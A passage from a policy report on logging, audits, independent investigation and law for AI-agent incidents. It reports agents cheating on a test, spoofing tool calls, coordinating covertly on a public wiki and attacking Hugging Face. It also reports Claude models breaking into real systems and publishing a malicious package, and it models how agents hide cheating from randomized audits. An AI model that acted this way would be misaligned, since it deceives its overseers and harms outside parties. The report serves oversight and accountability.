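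Some harms appear late. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that recruits staff for years, whose bias may become clear only when someone compares the decisions of many companies. Its records may have to be kept after the agent itself is retired. Even in a fast-moving incident, a short retention period can delete records that are still needed. A 30-day limit would have erased the records of 13 July, the last day of the agents' access to Hugging Face, by 12 August, about two weeks before Axios reported that states were demanding evidence from OpenAI.

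A company could balance these concerns by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The periods in this example are illustrative, and a company would have to lengthen any that were shorter than a legal minimum.

| Part of the record | Ordinary agents | High-risk agents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, entry counts and times | 10 years | 10 years | The outside custodian and auditors |
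| Types of action, permissions, approvals and versions | 1 year | 5 years | The company's investigators, and auditors on request |
| Full inputs, results and raw reasoning | 60 days | 1 year | Named investigators, with a second person's approval |
| Copies of system state | 14 days | 90 days | The system's owner, and investigators with the owner's approval |

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions, buy things through users' accounts or view material related to weapons. They also suggest restricting who can have a zero-data-retention arrangement, since an investigation may be impossible without the logs.

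When a company receives a complaint, a security alert or an outside request, it should immediately stop deleting any part of the affected runs. It should also keep complete records of a small random sample of ordinary runs for longer than usual. Otherwise, an auditor who arrives a year later will find complete records only of runs that already looked suspicious, and won't be able to tell how the agent normally behaves.

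Access to records can also vary. Chan and colleagues distinguish between statistics, records without names, and records that identify people. They also distinguish between seeing every record and seeing only those that match an approved request. A researcher studying how often agents fail may need only statistics, but someone investigating a stolen payment needs to know whose account was involved.

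A company can delete sensitive text without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only the text's fingerprint and the text itself is stored separately. The fingerprint stays after the deletion, so the chain still passes the check. As with reasoning, the company should add a random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could still test guesses about the deleted text against the fingerprint.

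### Audits of agents that can hide evidence

An agent that expects an audit may behave better, or it may put more effort into hiding what it does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, analyses this choice mathematically. In the model, an agent decides whether to break a rule and, if so, how much to conceal it. The provider decides how often to audit and how large the penalty is, which for an AI agent is a lower score under the objective the provider sets for it.

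Suppose an agent gains 20 points by cheating, and the penalty for getting caught is 100 points. An audit detects open cheating 90% of the time. The agent can hide its tracks by giving up 9 points, which reduces detection to 30%.

| Share of runs audited | Expected penalty for open cheating | Cost of hiding plus expected penalty | The agent's best choice | Share of cheating runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
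| 10% | 9 | 12 | Cheat openly | 9% |
| 20% | 18 | 15 | Cheat and hide it | 6% |
| 40% | 36 | 21 | Do not cheat | No cheating |

Doubling the audits from 10% to 20% of runs reduces the share of cheating runs that the auditor catches, because the agent starts to hide its cheating. A company that looked only at the number of violations found might think the agent had improved. When the auditor checks 40% of runs, the agent loses more than it gains by cheating, whether or not it hides it.

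The smallest share of audits that prevents hidden cheating is

p = (g − c) / (d × S),

where g is the gain from cheating, c the cost of hiding it, d the chance that an audit still detects it, and S the penalty. In this example p is 11/30, or about 37%. With a penalty of 1,000 it falls to 3.7%. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model, provided that evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out in advance which runs the auditor will examine, and the provider can make the penalty large enough.

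If hiding reduces d to zero, the formula has no solution. The agent gains 20 points, uses 9 to erase the evidence and keeps 11, no matter how often the provider audits or how large the penalty is. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make hiding use up more points, or reduce the gain from cheating, for example by giving credit to agents that stop when they cannot do a task honestly.

Larger penalties also fail if the agent can easily learn which runs the auditor will examine, because it can then cheat only on the others, which will be most runs if audits are rare. The auditor should therefore choose runs at random after they have ended, when the agent can no longer react to the choice.

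Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, and that the problem was the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw. The agents expected that at worst they would be disqualified and lose only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they had little credit to lose, and stopping would have earned them nothing. Because OpenAI had fixed the scoring method in advance, the agents could also benefit from learning how it worked.

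*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of training in which 30% of tasks are impossible. After a penalty for cheating, agents work honestly on the solvable tasks but hide their cheating on the impossible ones, unless they earn enough credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

These results are theoretical and depend on the agent understanding the odds and responding to the penalty as intended. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty on paper need not change what an agent prefers to do. Very large penalties are also dangerous if the audits are wrong. Half the tasks in tau-Bench Airline turned out to be flawed, and an auditor who relied on such a test could severely penalise honest work. Still, the model gives a company with a limited budget good reason to secure evidence that agents cannot erase before adding more audits, since extra audits of erasable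 evidence may mostly teach agents to hide better.

### Technical standards in progress

Several groups are writing standards for agents' records, but few of the standards are close to finished. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, the work is mainly Internet-Drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit one. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and publication does not mean the IETF endorses it.

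The drafts cover different parts of the problem. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies log entries with required fields for the agent's identity, action type and outcome, links them in a SHA-256 hash chain, and makes signatures optional. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a conversation format that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using for exchanges between users and agents. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) describes a single value that a third party can recompute to check that a record has not changed. Hood's log covers the creation, status changes and revocation of agents' identities, so it would not replace a record of agents' actions.

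Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is the broadest, and it leaves much of the detail to future specifications. Its current version, from September 2026, expires in March 2027. The versions by Emirdag, Hood, G, and Birkholz and colleagues have all expired.

The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. Voting on the draft ended in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached public consultation. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft separates required from recommended information, sets rules for third-party access and includes a section on monitoring the recording software.

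That draft lists events that should trigger an entry, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and human intervention. Its table of contents lists no separate trigger for ordinary tool calls. A company that recorded only these events might therefore have the user's request and the outcome but few of the steps in between, which would not be enough to investigate a long agent run.

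A company that needs a record now does not have to wait for these standards. It can convert its logs to another format later, but it cannot add information that the harness never saved.

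## What outside investigators need to see

Even a complete and tamper-evident record is of little use to outside investigators if the company holding it won't let them read it. Unless the law compels disclosure, investigators depend on an access agreement, a contract that sets what they may ask, what they can read, how long they have and how much they can publish.

### The agreement between OpenAI and METR

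METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack.

| Term | What they agreed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, about the models and their behaviour | Safeguards, training and OpenAI's own response |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Earlier message boards and later attacks on OpenAI's systems |
| Data | Raw transcripts and messages that OpenAI extracted | Direct searches of OpenAI's systems |
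| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis | The main model behind the attack |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Any power to require an answer |
| Time | Two days on site at first, six in the end | A full reading of the evidence |
| Payment | None, apart from free computing credit | – |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | All but thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning |

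Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was reasonable because the test's impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But the agreement omitted METR's proposed question about how the behaviour arose in training, so METR could examine the test's role in the attack but not the role of OpenAI's training.

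OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on that date. Checking this was outside METR's scope. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes one on a largely dormant programming wiki. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents over about two months. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. METR had no mandate to look for such cases because the agreement excluded the question of whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after they noticed agents exchanging messages in June.

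METR could search only the data that OpenAI gave it. On the first visit it received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more after asking for a broader set. It received the full copy of the message board late on the last day. On 3 August METR proposed a wider search, but offered to proceed without one if its report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the wider search would take much more time. After METR warned in its next draft that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI invited it back to read a nearly complete set. The prospect of a published warning may have helped METR get better data more than its original request did.

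A report based on the two days originally planned would have missed the spoofed tool calls. METR had AI agents search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but even with six days, its staff had no time to absorb much of the final analysis for three of them, including the evasion of security checks.

OpenAI also had an advantage in the exchange of drafts. It received six versions of METR's report in three weeks and drew on the investigation for its own account, which it published the same day. METR did not see OpenAI's account beforehand.

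### What a redaction statement tells the reader

METR says its report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. METR knew what OpenAI had removed, so the statement is useful evidence that nothing hidden would overturn those conclusions. But the statement covers only METR's conclusions on seven questions. OpenAI could have removed a fact of great public interest, such as a weakness in its safeguards, without making the statement false.

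Some redactions seem harmless. For example, the agent that coordinated much of the cheating appears as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI treated the second part of its name as confidential. Other redactions prevent readers from checking a result. METR first calculated that container resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. It considered this too high and settled on 3% to 4%, which fits its other evidence, but OpenAI redacted METR's reasons and part of its method.

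METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets and marked the parts it was unsure about with angle brackets. This helps because a paraphrase, like a reasoning summary, can make a guess read as fact. On 11 July an agent developed a much more powerful way to falsify tool calls, then considered whether it could use this to fake an honest solution. METR was limited to thirty quoted snippets, did not choose this passage as one of them, and found it too unclear to paraphrase. Readers learn only that the agent seemed uncertain, although its exact words might show what it intended to do.

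METR's reports on its work with Anthropic disclose very different amounts of redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as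 its honesty.

If companies can veto the publication of reviews, the published reviews can make the overall findings look too favorable, and no statement in them can correct this. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews are seriously critical and companies veto half of those. The public then sees 85 reviews, of which 15 (18%) are critical. The reviewers could truthfully state in all 85 that the company had removed nothing. An agreement that allows a veto should therefore let the reviewer announce that the company has used it.

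### Criticism of the inquiry and METR's reply

A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the criticism is fair.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. According to Nolan, Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison overstates how much evidence was lost, because OpenAI wiped compromised machines but kept the main model, many transcripts and copies of files that the agents had stored elsewhere. It also understates the amount of reading, since a person would need about a century to read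 the transcripts.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected to the relationship itself. METR did not take a fee, but it needs companies to keep giving it access, and he thinks this limits how hard it can press them. METR partly concedes this in a footnote, where it writes that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

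METR does publish disagreements with companies. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low but called several supporting claims weak. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's dependence on companies for access seems more likely to soften its wording than to reverse its findings. Readers can't measure any softening without METR's earlier drafts.

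In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complains that OpenAI had not released logs that members of Congress requested. OpenAI had instead referred them to METR's report and its own publications. A voluntary inquiry like METR's can therefore reduce pressure for fuller disclosure, even if the investigators are open about its limits.

METR nevertheless calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". It values the early access, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's willingness to extend the work. Without the inquiry, the public would have had mainly OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning. These are good reasons for a quick first inquiry, but a longer one is still needed, and METR's own proposals for finding root causes require much more access than it had.

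### Access for a root-cause inquiry

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to use AI to search the training data and count similar incidents. A deeper inquiry would include ablation tests, in which the company removes part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

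In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR had many transcripts and some interviews, but no access to the main model or its training data. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. METR could have used the model to test how readily it obeyed such messages, and the training data to look for the source of the habit, but the agreement covered neither. OpenAI had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers, which was sensible after the attack, but an agreement could allow a few supervised experiments on an isolated machine.

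METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has also given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. But giving investigators wider access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR had extensive non-public data but could publish little of the best evidence.

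### Anthropic's investigation of itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic instead believed that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

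In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the transcript after changing the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results to copies of the model that had not seen the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model's reasoning in the original run was biased towards continuing.

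Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

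Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, one of seven runs in the four incidents, so anyone can judge how obvious the signs were that the internet was real. The owners of the affected systems can also compare the transcript with their own logs. But outsiders can't use it to check the other six runs or tell whether the scan missed anything, and they can't repeat Anthropic's study of the model's internal computation without the weights.

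Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is another weakness. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The large search did find that incident, which is reassuring, but an outsider could test the search better with planted cases.

Anthropic's admission that its first diagnosis was wrong is fairly credible, since it made the company look worse. Outside checks are more important for its favourable findings that Claude never tried to conceal evidence and that no worse incidents turned up. METR's investigation will cover all four incidents.

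### The comparison with air accidents

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. After a serious accident in the United States, the operator must preserve the recorders, the wreckage and relevant documents until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody of them. The NTSB reads the recorders in its own laboratory. Airlines and manufacturers provide technical help, but the board decides the probable cause itself. It excludes representatives of claimants and insurers from the investigation.

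The board's purpose is to prevent further accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international agreement on civil aviation, such investigations are not meant to apportion blame or liability. US law keeps the board's report on probable cause out of civil suits for damages, although litigants can use factual reports by its staff. The law also bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but lets it publish relevant parts as a transcript. These protections make it easier for people to admit mistakes. Courts and regulators can still assign blame in separate proceedings.

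Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar federal investigator for serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*, it could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to limit it to that incident. The law could also protect some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a company did not face several technical investigations at once.

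Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face investigated its own servers without OpenAI's permission. However, it could not demand the agents' reasoning or question OpenAI's staff, so the case for a body with legal powers remains strong.

*AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* (MacKenzie) describes a coalition's request for a federal investigation with help from independent auditors. A report posted by the Office of Representative Lieu describes a bipartisan House bill that would require auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to check the security of the most powerful models. Regular audits might find weaknesses before an incident, but an investigator who can secure evidence would still be needed after one.

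The aviation model only partly fits AI. A flight recorder has a standard design and is built to survive a crash, and the NTSB knows what it should contain. AI companies differ in what they record, and an agent may have altered some of the records. The same company may also have trained the model, run the test and kept the only full transcript. A federal investigator would need rules on what companies must record before it could rely on their logs.

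AI incidents can also be easier to overlook than plane crashes. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the public learned of the German wiki through reporters. A duty to preserve evidence could start too late if it starts only when a company recognises an incident. Credible reports from victims and outside researchers should therefore also trigger it.

Unlike air-crash investigators, who cannot repeat a fatal flight with the same pilots, AI investigators can run a preserved model thousands of times under slightly different conditions. But these experiments may not reveal how the behaviour arose. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even though it had its own models and training data.

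Separating cause from blame is also harder for AI, which has no equivalent of the NTSB, the agency that leads most US accident investigations. OpenAI faces several inquiries, including one from Senator Josh Hawley, who sent the company 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena and accuses the company of a complete lack of oversight. An engineer who expects prosecutors to read an interview has good reason to say little. A safety investigator could protect interviews so that engineers can speak candidly about mistakes, while leaving the original logs available to courts.

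### Protecting secrets while allowing checks

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a record. A transcript may reveal how a company trains its models, contain a customer's medical details, or include a working attack that someone else could copy. These problems call for different safeguards.

| Reason for secrecy | Workable compromise | What the public still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
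| Trade secrets | Investigators read the raw text on site and publish a general description | That the description is fair |
| User privacy | The company replaces each name with a consistent label, and investigators see the name only if identity matters | That the labels are correct |
| Security | Investigators delay technical details until the affected parties have fixed the weakness | That the delay is necessary |

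Privacy was probably a minor obstacle in the Hugging Face case, because the transcripts came from tests, not customers' conversations. Security mattered more. METR left out some of the search terms used to select its first transcripts because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Privacy could be the main obstacle in an investigation of an agent that handles email. Investigators there might start with a small set of relevant messages and ask for more only when they could explain why they needed them.

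On-site reading lets investigators see raw evidence without taking copies away. Its main drawback is that they may find a mistake after they leave, when they can no longer check the evidence. METR did much of its editing off-site, and some of its findings come from a smaller, earlier set of transcripts because it didn't have time to repeat the analysis. Investigators should keep supervised access until they publish, and for a short period afterwards in case someone challenges a finding.

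Companies can also let reviewers compare a public report with the unredacted original. For a 2025 review, METR received Anthropic's full sabotage risk report, a draft internal review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and unredacted samples of test data. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence so that readers could see where they were relying on METR's word.

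A sealed annex would go further. The investigators would write a full report with every important quotation and calculation, and a public version that replaces confidential items with numbered descriptions. They would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report and deposit the text with an independent custodian. In a dispute, a court or a second investigator could open the annex, check it against the fingerprint, and compare each description with the original. For METR's inquiry, the annex could have held the more than 100 snippets of reasoning in its private report and the redacted reasons for its lower estimate of lost activity.

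A second outsider should also check every important paraphrase before publication. Checking a hundred or so snippets might take a day or two, far less time than a new investigation.

The agreement should also limit the grounds for redaction. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, which covers almost everything in an internal investigation. A narrower clause would let a company redact only named categories, such as training methods, personal data and unfixed security flaws, and require it to give a reason for each redaction. If the investigators objected, a neutral referee with access to both versions would decide by a fixed deadline. Many AI trade secrets lose their value quickly, so redactions made for commercial reasons could expire after a year unless the company persuaded the referee to extend them.

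## What laws and courts require to be kept and disclosed

METR read what OpenAI agreed to show it. A law or court order can compel a company to hand over more, but only if it covers the relevant evidence and that evidence still exists. Most recent AI laws require companies to write incident reports, but few require them to keep the records needed to check those reports. We therefore examine whether each rule would have secured the raw reasoning, tool records and system state from a run, or only an account of them.

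| Rule | When it applies | What it secures from an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging duty for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Some event logs, for at least six months |
| EU incident reports for high-risk systems | In practice, from the same dates | A report, and some protection for the system itself |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Since August 2026 | Whatever the Commission requests, if it still exists |
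| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A short incident report |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | An incident report |
| California's SB 524 | Since January 2026 | The first AI draft of a police report |
| US court preservation orders | Case by case | Any existing records that the order names |

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the broadest logging duty, but the duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 12*). The log must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article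 12*).

The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Suppose a hiring agent reads 300 applications and rejects 280. A log of each decision, with the time and model version, would help the employer monitor the system, but it would not show that the agent had rejected someone because of hidden instructions in another applicant's CV. To find that out, an investigator would need the full inputs and preferably the raw reasoning, and the article doesn't mention either.

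Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers must do the same, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so an employer that uses a hosted model does not have to keep reasoning it never received. Six months is also short for a hiring dispute. If the agent rejects an applicant on 1 March and she complains in October, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

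These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

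The logging duty therefore did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents. Even after 2027, it will probably not cover the coding agent that skipped 14 tests, because fixing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

### Incident reports and undisturbed evidence

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure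 or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to the protection of wreckage after an air crash, but it is much weaker. The provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for permission. The rule protects "the AI system concerned", which should include the model and its settings but may not include a customer's database that the agent damaged. Because the rule restricts investigations that alter the system, a company that wipes a machine purely to stop an attack could argue that the rule does not apply.

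Sources disagree about when the reporting duty starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates of 2027 and 2028. The later dates are probably right in practice, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who could owe a report. The earlier date still seems formally correct, because Article 73 is in a different chapter.

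### The Commission's powers over models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a provider, including for false or incomplete answers, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

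The Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include raw reasoning and tool records. But if the request comes months after an incident, the provider may already have deleted them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which they should keep the relevant information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. That information might include full transcripts, but the company initially decides what is relevant.

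The Omnibus gave the AI Office a more useful power over AI systems. When the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office can order the company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and seal them, and bring in independent experts. A company that resists an order can face daily penalties. The power seems to cover products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, with some exceptions. An order could preserve everything the company still has from a run, provided the AI Office can connect it to a duty under the Act. The Act's articles on models contain no similar power to order retention.

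The AI Office can request information from a company in two ways. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the company must answer and can also be fined for leaving something out. The second form is much better for an investigator, because omission is the easiest way to mislead with genuine records.

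### Whether the rules reach research models

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act exempts models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, but the main model in that attack was an internal research model OpenAI had never released.

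The research exemption makes sense for a university laboratory, and the Act's introduction gives freedom of science as a reason for it. It fits less well when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and some of them break into another company's servers. One argument for applying the Act is that a company may put a model into service by using it for its own work, even if it never sells the model. A model that writes a company's software every day is not obviously used for the "sole purpose" of research. This argument is weaker if the company was only testing the model.

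The other argument depends on which models took part. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for pre-release testing should not cover OpenAI's use of it. Anthropic's incidents raise the same question, so an investigator would need the release date of each model and the date of each run. Under the current wording, the same attack could be reportable for about 5% of the agents and exempt for the rest, which would be an odd result.

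OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The notification does not show whether the company was required to make it.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be one way around the exemption.

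Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

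*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions the Commission later asked about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but a company can answer all of them in prose. Unless the Commission also asks for transcripts and compares them with the victims' logs, it will have two more company accounts of events the companies have already described.

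Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are less confident. They argue that the strictest duties rely on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify. They are right about this weakness, since even a large fine for a false answer won't deter providers if the Commission can't tell that the answer is false.

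### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have released the models. It therefore covers internal research models more clearly than the EU's Act does. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

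The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The attack might qualify, because OpenAI's agents falsified tool records during a test of hacking, not of deception. But the agents were trying to deceive a scorer they imagined, which may not count as deceiving their developer. OpenAI could also argue that the agents' small trials of spoofing did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

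Even if the event did qualify, the report would contain little evidence. The law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It does not require the developer to attach or keep transcripts. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 has a better rule on redactions. A developer that removes confidential material from a safety document it is required to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A similar rule for incident transcripts would have resolved many of the questions about OpenAI's redactions of METR's report.

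The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The exception would probably protect a company that repeated a false tool result an agent had inserted into a transcript, if the company had no reason to doubt the entry. After the events of July 2026, a company that knows its agents could have altered a transcript would find it harder to argue that relying on it without checking was reasonable.

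New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had stricter record-keeping rules. Developers would have had to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records until five years after a model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on condition of amendments that replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. The earlier rules would have helped auditors check safety claims, but they covered only planned tests, not an agent's ordinary work.

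The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would expose customers' data and working attacks. Requiring companies to preserve the traces and show them to an investigator would provide most of the benefit with much less exposure.

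### The first draft of a police report

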